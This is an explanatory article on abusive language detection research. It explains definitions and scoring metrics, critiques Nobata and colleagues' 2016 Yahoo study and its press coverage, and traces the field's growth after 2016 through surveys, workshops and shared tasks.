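# Abusive language detection research since Nobata et al. (2016): growth, surveys, models, datasets and overstated scores

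## What is abusive language detection, and how is a detector scored?

Abusive language detection is the use of software to find insulting, hateful or threatening text. It is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and most of the work concerns comments and social media posts. A program called a classifier takes a text and outputs either a label, such as "abusive" or "clean", or a score, such as 0.87. A threshold turns scores into labels. For example, a site might send every text that scores above 0.8 to a moderator. Moderation is the obvious use, and Perspective API's *How it Works*, which describes a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, also mentions feedback to commenters and filters for readers.

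Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of labelled text. Of these, 34 use the minimum of two labels, recording only whether a text is abusive (or hateful, or toxic). Another 24 sort each text into exactly one of three or more classes, for example hate speech, other offensive language and neither. Four allow several labels at once. The largest group, 54 datasets, arranges its labels in a tree, and 43 of those trees start with the same yes-or-no choice as the two-label datasets before branching into details such as the target of the abuse.

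### Overlapping terms

Researchers don't agree on what "abusive" covers. *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016), a study from Yahoo, used "abusive language" to cover hate speech, derogatory language and profanity. Hate speech attacks or demeans a group because of race, religion, disability, gender, sexual orientation or a similar trait. Derogatory language attacks a person or a group without being hate speech. Profanity is swearing and sexual remarks. This broad sense is the most convenient for discussing the whole field, since it covers nearly everything researchers have tried to detect.

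Other papers define these terms differently. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, uses "abuse" for swearing, name-calling and general rudeness, and labels hate speech separately. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) treat "offensive" as broader than "abusive", because they take abuse to involve intent, which offence need not. They also distinguish hate speech from personal attacks, which target an individual and may have nothing to do with that person's identity, and from cyberbullying, which is repeated over time against a victim who cannot easily fight back. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". That definition depends on how other people react and could apply to a comment that contains no insult.

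Hate speech and swearing are the two categories a newcomer is most likely to confuse. In the *THOS* (2023) Twitter dataset, about 55% of the texts labelled as hate speech contain no offensive language, and much of the offensive language is not hate speech. A detector that searched for rude words would therefore miss a lot of hate speech and flag a lot of harmless swearing.

The definitions also contradict each other. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, compared 23 papers and found that some treat toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while others treat offensive speech as a kind of toxicity. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, describe a 2022 dataset that reserves "hate speech" for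 abuse that threatens or incites violence and labels humiliation, discrimination and insults as "offensive language". Several other datasets label all of it as hate speech. If a classifier were trained on the 2022 dataset and tested on one of the others, correct uses of the "offensive language" label it had learned would be counted as errors.

According to *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), very few computer science papers on hate speech detection define their terms. Definitions are more common among datasets. Wang and colleagues found that only 23 of the 135 datasets, or 17%, come without one, while 71 borrow an earlier definition and 41 supply their own. Both findings can be true, since people who build a dataset have to tell annotators something, while people who later train on it don't. But even a stated definition may be a poor guide. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*,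 Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the definitions of six datasets. One was a list of eleven tests for a hateful tweet, including support for certain hashtags. Another covered language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to humiliate its members. For a third, from a Jigsaw competition, they could find no specific definitions of the categories. They concluded that most of the public datasets were incompatible.

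### Directed or generalised, explicit or implicit

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, tried to avoid the dispute over names by arguing that hate speech, cyberbullying and other types of abuse differ mainly in whether they are directed at a specific individual or entity or at a generalised group, and in whether they are explicit or implicit. These two distinctions give four combinations. The examples below are invented, and Ruritania is fictional.

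| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | "Sam, you are an idiot." | "Do explain it again, Sam, we so enjoy your genius." |
| **Generalised** | "Ruritanians are stupid." | "Count the spoons after a Ruritanian comes to dinner." |

Cyberbullying belongs in the top row. Hate speech can belong in either row, because a person can attack one Ruritanian for being Ruritanian or attack Ruritanians as a group.

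Each cell calls for different methods. Finding the target helps detect directed abuse, so names, usernames and pronouns are useful evidence. Generalised abuse falls on a fairly small set of groups, and each group attracts its own insults, so a word list for each may help. Keywords often reveal explicit abuse, but Waseem and colleagues warn against relying on them alone, since people, including the victims of such abuse, also use abusive terms colloquially. Implicit abuse is harder to detect. The remark about Sam's genius contains only pleasant words, and the one about spoons is an insult only to a reader who knows what it insinuates. Users of some forums have even used the names of well-known technology companies as stand-ins for slurs, which a word list cannot catch.

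The typology is still in use. *To Jev or Not?*, an evaluation of hate-speech moderation from October 2026, describes test cases that carry a label for general or directed hate. Later schemes mostly add to the typology. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues merged the labels of 18 datasets into a taxonomy with 17 dimensions, which keeps target and directness and adds others such as intensity and theme. They also identify attacks on a belief system, a country or an ideology, which don't obviously fit any of the four cells. They leave these attacks out of their definition of abuse because people need room to criticise ideas. The typology doesn't settle what counts as abuse, and Waseem and colleagues did not claim that it would.

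### From labelled texts to a test

Most detectors learn from labelled data, which are texts that human annotators have marked. Where several annotators mark the same text, researchers usually keep the majority's label, which hides any disagreement. They then split the data into a training set, which they use to train the detector, and a test set, whose labels were not used in training, which they use to measure its performance. Large language models can also classify texts from a written instruction alone, with no labelled examples (zero-shot use), but testing them still requires a labelled test set.

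Holding texts back guards against a classifier that has memorised its examples, but not against an unrepresentative dataset. As Yin and Zubiaga note, the method assumes that the training texts, test texts and all future texts come from the same distribution, and if a dataset contains mostly tweets about one television show, the test set will too.

The score from a single split into training and test data can be high or low by chance. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into equal parts, often five, then train on four and test on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the scores. Nobata and colleagues did this with about 950,000 comments from Yahoo Finance.

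Abusive texts are usually scarce, and a classifier trained on 60 abusive comments and 940 clean ones may learn little about abuse. Researchers therefore often use oversampling, which means copying the abusive comments until the classes are closer in size. This is fine if they copy only within the training set. If they copy before splitting the data, duplicates of the same comment end up in both the training and test sets, and the score then includes correct answers on comments the classifier was trained on. This is a form of data leakage, in which test information reaches the model during training. Yin and Zubiaga cite a case in which it raised a published score.

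### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 comments, of which 60 are abusive. It flags 80 comments, 45 of which are abusive. Its scores are calculated from four counts: 45 abusive comments flagged, 35 non-abusive comments flagged, 15 abusive comments missed, and 905 non-abusive comments left unflagged.

| | Abusive | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
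| **Not flagged** | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here (45 + 905) / 1,000, or 95%. A detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 94%, because it would be right about all 940 clean comments. The base rate, which is the share of comments that are abusive, is 6% in this example and was 5.9% in Nobata and colleagues' Yahoo Finance data. When the base rate is this low, accuracy mostly measures how many comments are clean.

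Precision and recall look at the abusive class directly:

- Precision = correct flags / all flags = 45 / 80 = 0.56
- Recall = correct flags / all abusive texts = 45 / 60 = 0.75

So 44% of the comments flagged are not abusive, and the detector misses a quarter of the abusive ones. Moving the threshold to lower one of these rates tends to raise the other. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same detector would have lower precision on a site with less abuse.

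The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged all 1,000 comments would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.06. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, but the F1 is 0.11.

The scores so far treat abuse as the class of interest. One can also compute F1 for the clean class, which is 0.97 here, and combine the classes in several ways. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the two F1 scores, (0.64 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.81, so each class counts equally regardless of its size. Weighted F1 is a mean that weights each class by its size. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the decisions before calculating F1, and it equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.

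| Measure | The detector | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (= micro F1) | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Macro F1 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| F1, abusive class | 0.64 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0 |

The same detector could be reported with "F1 = 0.95" in one paper and "F1 = 0.64" in another. Weighted F1 seems to add little to accuracy here, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer it.

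*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that researchers use "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The difference is negligible for the detector in the example, but it can reach 0.5. One of the paper's test cases amounts to a detector that catches all 100 abusive texts and wrongly flags 10,000 of 10,100 clean ones. It scores 0.02 under the first formula and 0.50 under the second. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which seems right for a field where lopsided errors are common. Readers often can't tell which formula a paper uses. Opitz later checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8%.

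Kappa, in the last row of the table, corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The detector flags 8% of comments and 6% are abusive, so flags assigned at random would match the true labels 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 = 87% of the time. The observed agreement is 95%, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare annotators with each other. Waseem and colleagues, for instance, contrast 93% agreement on cyberbullying with kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on hate speech, harassment and offensive language, and infer that annotators find bullying easier to judge. Those figures are on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show this, though it may be true. In the example above, 95% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.62.

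### Scoring a ranking

The measures so far need a threshold, but AUC and average precision measure how well the scores rank abusive texts above clean ones. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It equals the mean of the precision values at each abusive text in the ranking, each computed over that text and all those ranked above it.

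In this example, a detector ranks six comments from highest score to lowest: clean, abusive, clean, abusive, clean, clean. The abusive comment ranks higher in five of the eight possible pairs of one abusive and one clean comment, so AUC is 0.625. Precision is 1/2 at the first abusive comment and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.50. Swapping the top two comments corrects one mistake and raises both AUC and average precision to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUC to 0.75, but raises average precision only to 0.58. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any neighbouring pair in the wrong order adds the same amount to AUC, but adds more to average precision when the pair is nearer the top.

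The two measures also have different baselines. Random scores give an average precision of about the base rate, so 0.30 is poor if half the texts are abusive but quite good if 6% are. As a result, the two measures can seem to disagree sharply. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, includes a simulated example with rare positives where AUC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

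Which should a reader trust when abuse is rare? Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour precision and recall, because these show how many of the flags will be correct. McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that rarity alone makes average precision the better measure for comparing models. They add that it can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more frequent, at the expense of the others. I don't think

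 the two positions really conflict. Saito and Rehmsmeier are concerned with judging a finished model, McDermott and colleagues largely with choosing between models before anyone knows how they will be used. A moderation team with time to read only the few hundred highest-scoring comments has good reason to look at average precision. A team trying not to miss a single threat should care more about the abusive comments with low scores, and those are the ones to which average precision gives the least weight.

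## What did Nobata and colleagues show in 2016?

Nobata and colleagues presented their study at the World Wide Web conference in Montreal in April 2016. They trained a detector on readers' comments from two Yahoo sites, Finance and News, and compared many of the kinds of evidence earlier researchers had used, testing them on the same comments. Combining them all worked best, but short strings of characters alone came close, and on one dataset they did almost as well as the whole system.

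### Word lists and early classifiers

Most commercial filters at the time relied on blacklists (lists of banned words) and regular expressions (patterns that match several spellings of a word). Blacklists miss new insults and disguised spellings. Sood, Antin and Churchill, in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (2012), reported that such systems had very poor recall and were easy to get around. They added edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. "Stup1d" is one change away from "stupid", so a filter can match them. They also paid online workers to label about 6,500 comments and, according to Nobata and colleagues, were the first to use crowdsourcing for abusive language.

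Classifiers that learn from examples have been used to detect abuse since at least 1997. In *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey of the field, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019) trace the first documented method to Spertus, who that year wrote 47 linguistic rules by hand and trained a decision tree on their results. The data were 1,222 private messages to the webmasters of controversial sites. The system identified 64% of the abusive test messages and correctly classified 98% of the others as non-abusive. In 2009, Dawei Yin and colleagues looked for harassment on Kongregate, Slashdot and MySpace, using the words of each post, foul language near pronouns, and the post's similarity to its neighbours. Harassment made up between 0.87% and 3.3% of the posts on the three sites, or fewer than 170 posts in total.

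William Warner and Julia Hirschberg (2012) treated the detection of antisemitic hate speech as a problem of working out whether a word that can be hateful or harmless is hateful in a given passage. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.63 on 1,000 paragraphs, 9% of them antisemitic. In the same year, Ying Chen and colleagues reported a precision of 98% and a recall of 94% for inflammatory sentences in YouTube comments. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the two teams were looking for different things in different texts. Nobata and colleagues complained that nearly every earlier study had its own test data and that the field had no standard set on which to compare methods.

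The closest thing to a direct rival also came from Yahoo. Djuric, Zhou and colleagues, in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings* (2015), used a technique called paragraph2vec, which represents each word and each comment as a list of numbers (200 in this case). Training adjusts the numbers until they predict a word well from the five words on either side of it and from the comment that contains it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. For instance, the researchers found that the words closest to one disguised swearword were its other spellings and related swearwords. They then trained logistic regression, a standard classifier, to separate hateful comments from clean ones using the comments' numbers.

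This gave an AUC of 0.8007, against 0.7889 for a "bag of words", which counts each word and ignores order. A gain of one point is small for a more complex method. Djuric and colleagues had also removed special characters from the text before training, which discarded useful clues that someone is trying to evade a filter, such as a dollar sign in place of an "s".

### The Yahoo comments

Nobata and colleagues reused Djuric's data and added several collections of their own. The sizes given below for the four large collections come from Mishra and colleagues.

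| Collection | Comments | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, main set | 759,402 | 7.0% |
| News, main set | 1,390,774 | 16.4% |
| Finance, for the test over time | 448,436 | 3.4% |
| News, for the test over time | 726,073 | 9.7% |
| Djuric's Finance data | 951,736 | 5.9% |
| Evaluation set | 2,000 | 50% |

Yahoo employees trained in this kind of judgement moderated the comments, but they were not the only source of labels. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), two members of the same team, say in their follow-up, *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, that the labels in Djuric's data came from in-house raters, user complaints and software that matched abusive patterns. If software supplied some of the labels, a classifier can raise its score by relearning the software's patterns, even where those labels were wrong. Neither paper reports how many labels came from each source, so the size of this effect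 is unknown.

Djuric and colleagues describe 56,280 comments in their data as hate speech, while Nobata and colleagues describe the same comments as abusive, a category that by their definition includes ordinary swearing.

To get an evaluation set with cleaner labels, the researchers had three trained raters judge every comment in a sample from March and April 2015, then kept 1,000 comments marked abusive and 1,000 marked clean.

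### Four kinds of evidence

The detector itself was simple. Nobata and colleagues used the regression model in Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source program for learning from very large datasets. A model of this kind gives each feature of a text a weight, positive if the feature points towards abuse and negative if it points away, and adds up the weights of the features it finds. They set it up with room for about 268 million weights. The features came in four classes:

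- **N-grams.** These are runs of three to five characters, including spaces, plus single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Linguistic features.** Most of these are counts: the length of the comment, capital letters, punctuation, web links, words missing from an English dictionary, words on a blacklist. Some point towards civility, such as the number of politeness words.
- **Syntactic features.** A parser works out which words depend on which others, so the model can link a group's name to an insult several words later. Pairs of neighbouring words can't do that.
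- **Distributional features.** These are embeddings of the kind Djuric and colleagues used. Two versions average the numbers for all the words in a comment, and a third, comment2vec, learns numbers for the comment as a whole.

Character n-grams can match parts of a misspelled word. With underscores marking the spaces on either side, the three-character runs in "stupid" are _st, stu, tup, upi, pid and id_. The runs in "stup1d" are _st, stu, tup, up1, p1d and 1d_, half of which match the original. "Stuupid" keeps five of the original six. A model that uses only whole words would treat both misspellings as unknown unless those exact spellings were in its training data. A character model can still use the matching runs, and if "p1d" appears in enough abusive comments, the model will learn a separate weight for it.

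The drawback is that "cupid" also contains upi, pid and id_, though longer runs such as "stup" help the model distinguish it from "stupid". Putting a space between every letter of "stupid" breaks all the original runs, although a model could learn to treat the spacing as a possible sign of abuse.

Chen and colleagues had corrected spelling before they looked for abuse. Nobata and colleagues mostly left misspellings in because they thought these were evidence of abuse. They tidied the text slightly for the first three feature classes, for example by replacing repeated punctuation with a single marker.

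### What the scores show

The researchers trained on 80% of the comments in the main Finance and News sets and tested on the other 20%. They used five-fold cross-validation for Djuric's data, as Djuric and colleagues had done. These are the F-scores for the main features, each used alone, and for all of them together, with AUC for Djuric's data.

| Features | Finance, F | News, F | Djuric's data, F | Djuric's data, AUC |
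|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist lookup | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 | – |
| Linguistic | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 | 0.6463 |
| Syntactic | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.651 | 0.7902 |
| Comment2vec | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.8521 |
| Word n-grams | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.8532 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.9037 |
| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.9055 |

The blacklist did badly, as expected. On Djuric's data it missed 44% of the abusive comments, and nearly half of its flags were wrong.

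Adding the other features to character n-grams raised the F-score by about seven points on Finance and five on News. On Djuric's data, it raised the F-score by less than one point and AUC by 0.0018. The full system had higher precision there than character n-grams alone (0.773 against 0.732) but lower recall (0.794 against 0.821), so it missed more abuse. A site that wanted to catch as much abuse as possible could reasonably have skipped the parser and the embeddings.

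Nobata and colleagues report how well each class of features scores alone, but not how far the full system's score drops when that class is removed. We therefore can't tell from the table which of the extra features improved the full system. Syntax features alone score 0.748 on News, but the n-grams may already carry much of the same information.

In the headline comparison, the full system beat the AUC of Djuric and colleagues by ten points. This result supports the claim that character n-grams beat the comment embeddings of 2015 on this data. Nobata and colleagues go too far when they describe it as ordinary language features outperforming deep learning. Their own comment2vec, which rests on nearly the same idea as Djuric's method and uses half as many numbers per comment, scored 0.8521, so about five of the ten points separate two versions of the same technique. Paragraph2vec is also a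 shallow network, which averages some vectors and makes a prediction from the result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about later neural models that read a text in order and take context into account.

### Characters against words

Character n-grams had higher F-scores than words in all three columns, but by only 0.004 on Finance. Mehdad and Tetreault compared the two more carefully on Djuric's data, using runs of one to five characters and one to five words in two kinds of model.

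One method was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two classes. For each n-gram, they calculated the ratio of its frequency in abusive comments to its frequency in clean ones, and used the logarithm of that ratio as an input. For the other method, they trained two neural language models, one on abusive comments and one on clean comments, and assigned each new comment to the class whose model gave it the higher probability.

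| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, words | 60 | 84 | 70 | 89 |
| Support vector machine, characters | 72 | 83 | 77 | 92 |
| Language models, words | 72 | 59 | 65 | 82 |
| Language models, characters | 78 | 60 | 68 | 85 |
| Nobata and colleagues, all features | 79 | 77 | 78 | 91 |

Character features outperformed word features in both models, and nearly all of the gain was in recall. The support vector machine caught 12 more of every 100 abusive comments, with almost no change in precision. This is consistent with characters helping to detect abuse that a word model can't recognise, and when the researchers examined cases where the two approaches differed, characters did best on disguised and irregular spellings. They suggest that commenters learn which words a site blocks and find ways to avoid the block. If so, the advantage should shrink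 on sites with little moderation, where commenters have no reason to disguise insults, though the researchers didn't test this.

Mehdad and Tetreault also say that their character-only model beat the system of Nobata and colleagues. It scored one point higher on AUC but one point lower on F1, so it is fairer to call the result a tie, which is still impressive for a method with no parser, blacklist or embeddings. When Mehdad and Tetreault combined their best models, F1 rose to 79 and AUC to 93.

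### Where the raters disagreed

The three trained raters of the evaluation set shared one set of guidelines. They agreed 92.2% of the time on whether a comment was abusive, with a kappa of 0.843, but only 60.3% of the time on the kind of abuse (hate speech, derogatory language or profanity), with a kappa of 0.456.

Nobata and colleagues then paid untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk two cents a comment to label abuse. These workers agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a comment was abusive or clean, with a kappa of only 0.401, and 40.5% of the time on the kind of abuse, with a kappa of 0.213. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers might not do the task well enough without more training or more judges per comment.

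That may be right, but the two kappas are less comparable than they look. The formula for kappa implies that the trained raters would have agreed by chance about 50% of the time and the crowdworkers about 78%. Crowdworkers would agree by chance that often if they put roughly 87% of the comments in the same category. Either they failed to recognise a lot of abuse, which would support the researchers' conclusion, or they saw a batch with much less abuse in it, which would weaken that conclusion. The researchers do not say whether both groups judged the same comments.

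On the evaluation set as a whole the detector had an F-score of 0.826. Where all three raters agreed it was 0.839, and where only two did it was 0.431. (The text of the paper gives the last figure as 0.826, apparently by mistake; the results table has 0.431.) This looks like a collapse on the hard cases. The published scores are precise enough to recover the counts behind them, and the counts are more interesting:

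| | All three raters agreed | Two of three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,766 | 234 |
| Abusive, by majority vote | 963 | 37 |
| Abusive comments caught | 811 (84%) | 14 (38%) |
| Clean comments wrongly flagged | 158 of 803 (20%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| All decisions correct | 82% | 84% |

The detector missed most of the abuse among the disputed comments, but only 37 of those comments were abusive, and it was right about as often on disputed comments as on the rest. The F-score fell so far partly because abuse was much rarer among the disputed comments, which lowers precision. In 197 of the 234 disputes, only one of the three raters saw abuse.

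A bigger worry is that the detector wrongly flagged about 17% of the clean comments in the whole evaluation set. The equivalent figure for Djuric's data is about 1.5%, again calculated from the published scores. Nobata and colleagues call the performance on the two sets comparable, but the F-scores are similar only because half of the evaluation set is abusive. If the detector flagged 17% of clean comments on a site where 7% of comments are abusive, about three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

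It may have been so much worse because the clean comments in the evaluation set were unusually difficult. Nobata and colleagues questioned whether some of the false alarms were really false, including an insult that two of the three raters had marked as clean, and some comments about violence were impossible to judge without the rest of the thread. The scores on the big datasets may also have been inflated, because pattern-matching software had supplied some of their labels.

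### The test over time

Insults change, so a detector may go stale. To measure this, the researchers cut a year of later comments into consecutive slices of 20,000 and compared three ways of training:

1. **Original** used the model trained on the main set and never updated it.
2. **Each Slice** trained a new model on one slice and tested it on the next.
3. **Accumulated** trained on all the slices so far and tested on the next.

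Accumulated did best on both sites. By the final slice, its F-score was about five points higher than Original's, though Original was trained on a larger set. Most of the benefit of adding data came in the first few slices. Each Slice scored 10 to 15 points below the others on Finance, but on News it was only about five points below Original, which had about 55 times as much training data.

Nobata and colleagues take this as evidence that recent data is more useful than a large amount of old data. The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment has a flaw because the share of abusive comments was also lower in the later period. It was 3.4% on Finance, down from 7.0% in the main set, and 9.7% on News, down from 16.4%. If a detector has a precision and recall of 0.80 when 7% of comments are abusive, and that share drops to 3.4% while the language stays the same, its precision falls to about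 0.65 and its F-score to 0.72. Original was trained on data with twice the share of abuse, so it would tend to flag too many comments, while Accumulated was trained on the new mixture. Some of the five points could therefore reflect a change in the amount of abuse rather than in its language. Comparing AUC would have helped to separate the two, since AUC doesn't depend on the base rate in this way.

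### Did it catch 90% of abuse?

In July 2016, the press reported the study in much simpler terms. Morris (2016) wrote in Fortune's *A New Kind of AI Spots 90% of Online Abuse* that the system matched human judgement in up to 90% of its classifications. Engadget's *Yahoo researchers built a powerful new online abuse detector* reported that it identified abusive language about 90% of the time and credited word embeddings. The Next Web's *Yahoo's anti-abuse AI is better than humans at spotting online trolls* (2016) made the strongest claim, describing the system's accuracy as "unmatched by humans".

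The figure in the study closest to 90% is the AUC of 0.9055, which measures how well the detector ranks pairs of comments. On the same data, the detector caught 79.4% of the abuse, and its accuracy works out to about 97%.

The claim about humans is wrong. On the evaluation set, the detector agreed with the majority of the raters on about 83% of comments, while any two trained raters agreed with each other on 92%. Even the crowdworkers, whom The Next Web called the worst at spotting abuse, agreed with each other on 87%. Simple averages of word embeddings had an AUC of 0.84 at best, well below character n-grams. Of the three reports, only The Next Web rightly pointed out that nobody had yet tried the system on anything except Yahoo's own comments.

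### The claims to be first, and the missing data

In their abstract, Nobata and colleagues describe their corpus as the first of its kind. This can't be literally true, because Spertus had labelled messages for abuse 19 years earlier, in work they don't cite. The body of the paper claims more narrowly that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first public dataset of abusive language with several judgements per comment and with subcategories of abuse. The word "public" excludes Warner and Hirschberg's carefully annotated hate speech data, which they couldn't release, and the other conditions exclude a public set of insults from a competition on the website Kaggle. The narrower claim therefore depends on whether Nobata and colleagues' data was released.

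They also say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study a computational approach to abusive language over time. This is plausible, since the earlier studies they review all used fixed datasets. Mehdad and Tetreault credit them with also being the first to test many of the existing features on one common corpus. Both had worked on the 2016 study, so they are not neutral, but this was probably its most important contribution because it showed that an easily computed feature accounted for most of the performance.

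Yahoo planned to release the evaluation set through Webscope, its programme for sharing data with researchers. In July 2016 Morris was still reporting that the release would come soon. McMaster University Library's *Yahoo Webscope Program Datasets* describes Webscope access as limited to faculty and university researchers who accept a data sharing agreement, which excludes companies and independent developers. The planned release covered only the small evaluation set, which is enough to test a detector but not to train one like Yahoo's, because that detector was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments.

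Researchers outside Yahoo seem to have got little use out of any of this data. In *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (2021), Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues surveyed the public datasets of abusive comments from news sites and found that the English ones all had fewer than 2,000 comments. They cited Nobata and colleagues as an example of larger data that "are not made available". They may have meant the training data, and some university group may have obtained the 2,000 comments through Webscope. But the follow-up that used Djuric's million comments came from Yahoo staff, and anyone outside the company who wanted to build on the 2016 result had to start by collecting their own dataset.

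## How did research grow after 2016, and what do the surveys say about it?

Researchers published only a few papers a year on detecting abusive language before 2017, then averaged about a hundred a year over the next four years. Jahan and Oussalah (2021) give the clearest count in *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing*. They searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, a computing archive, for work published since 2000, and had collected 463 papers when they stopped on 18 March 2021.

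| Period | Papers | Papers per year | Papers using deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2010–2016 | 25 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 2017 to March 2021 | 437 | about 104 | 96 |

The figure for 2010–2016 is too low, partly because the vocabulary has changed. Early researchers wrote about "flames", "hostile messages", "profanity" and "insults", while Jahan and Oussalah searched for hate speech, sexism, racism, cyberbullying, and abusive or offensive language. They also searched for phrases such as "BERT hate speech", which can only find recent papers, because BERT (a neural language model from Google) didn't exist until 2018. *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* (Schmidt and Wiegand, 2017) cites about 25 works from 2010–2016, and many of them are missing from Jahan and Oussalah's tables of important papers. Together the two surveys cite more than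 30 works from those years.

Still, only an enormous undercount could account for the growth. Even if the true number of papers for 2010–2016 were 50, the yearly rate would have risen about fifteenfold. Computer scientists also published more overall in those years, but surely not by that much.

Some reported counts are much larger. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, reports that in June 2024 a search for "hate speech" returned 6,570 results in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, and 116,000 in Google Scholar. These counts can include papers that mention hate speech only once, in the introduction. Jahan and Oussalah kept about 1% of their initial 44,030 search hits.

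### The workshop and the competitions

The field's own workshop gives a rough guide to growth after 2021. The first Workshop on Abusive Language Online met in Vancouver on 4 August 2017 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The organisers received 21 submissions and accepted 14, including the typology by Waseem, Davidson and colleagues and papers on Arabic, Chinese and Slovene. They wanted the workshop to reach beyond computer science, so every paper had at least one reviewer from outside language processing as well as three from within it. One invited speaker was Carol Todd, who after her daughter's suicide had founded an organisation to raise awareness of online exploitation and abuse.

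The workshop later became the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms. For its ninth edition, WOAH (2025) received 72 submissions for the published proceedings, over three times the 2017 figure, and accepted 38. The workshop had no overall growth from 2021 to 2024, then grew by about half in 2025. The archive's page for the *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* lists 25 papers in 2021, 25 in 2022, 19 in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. (The last figure is one more than the number accepted, perhaps because the archive counts the preface.) These counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, since a workshop has limited room and researchers can send their papers to the main conferences.

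Competitions drew far more people than the workshop did. In these competitions, called shared tasks, the organisers release labelled training data, then rank teams' predictions for a test set whose labels they have withheld. The best-known one in this field is OffensEval, which ran at SemEval in 2019 and 2020 and asked teams to find offensive tweets. According to Jahan and Oussalah, 104 teams took part in its main subtask in 2019, and 145 teams submitted official results in 2020. More than 800 teams had signed up in 2019, so most never submitted anything.

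HatEval, another SemEval task from 2019, covered hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. Shared tasks like these also produced data that others could use. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, and ten of them came from shared tasks.

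The competitions make the publication counts harder to interpret. Seventy of the 2020 OffensEval teams wrote papers describing their systems, nearly three times as many papers as Jahan and Oussalah found for all of 2010–2016. These papers mostly try variations of the same few models on the same data. The competitions also influenced which languages people studied. In Jahan and Oussalah's collection, 5% of the work was on Danish, 4% on Greek and only 1% on Chinese. OffensEval 2020 included Danish and Greek, and Jahan and Oussalah suggest that Chinese lagged because the big competitions left it out.

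The winning scores are poor evidence of progress. The best F1 for English rose from 0.829 at OffensEval 2019 to 0.920 at OffensEval 2020, but the training and test data were different, so the rise doesn't show that detectors improved. Scores also differed widely between competitions in the same year. At HASOC 2020, the best scores for English, German and Hindi were only 0.51 to 0.52.

Comparisons within a single competition are more useful because all the teams faced the same test. In 2019, seven of the top ten teams used BERT. The winner was 1.4 points ahead of second place, and less than a point separated second place from sixth. The best team without BERT came fifth. BERT was clearly a good choice, but on this test its advantage over a well-built older network was small.

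### Why did the growth start then?

The growth has four plausible explanations: pressure on platforms, easy access to tweets, neural networks, and two influential papers from 2016. No survey has tried to separate their effects.

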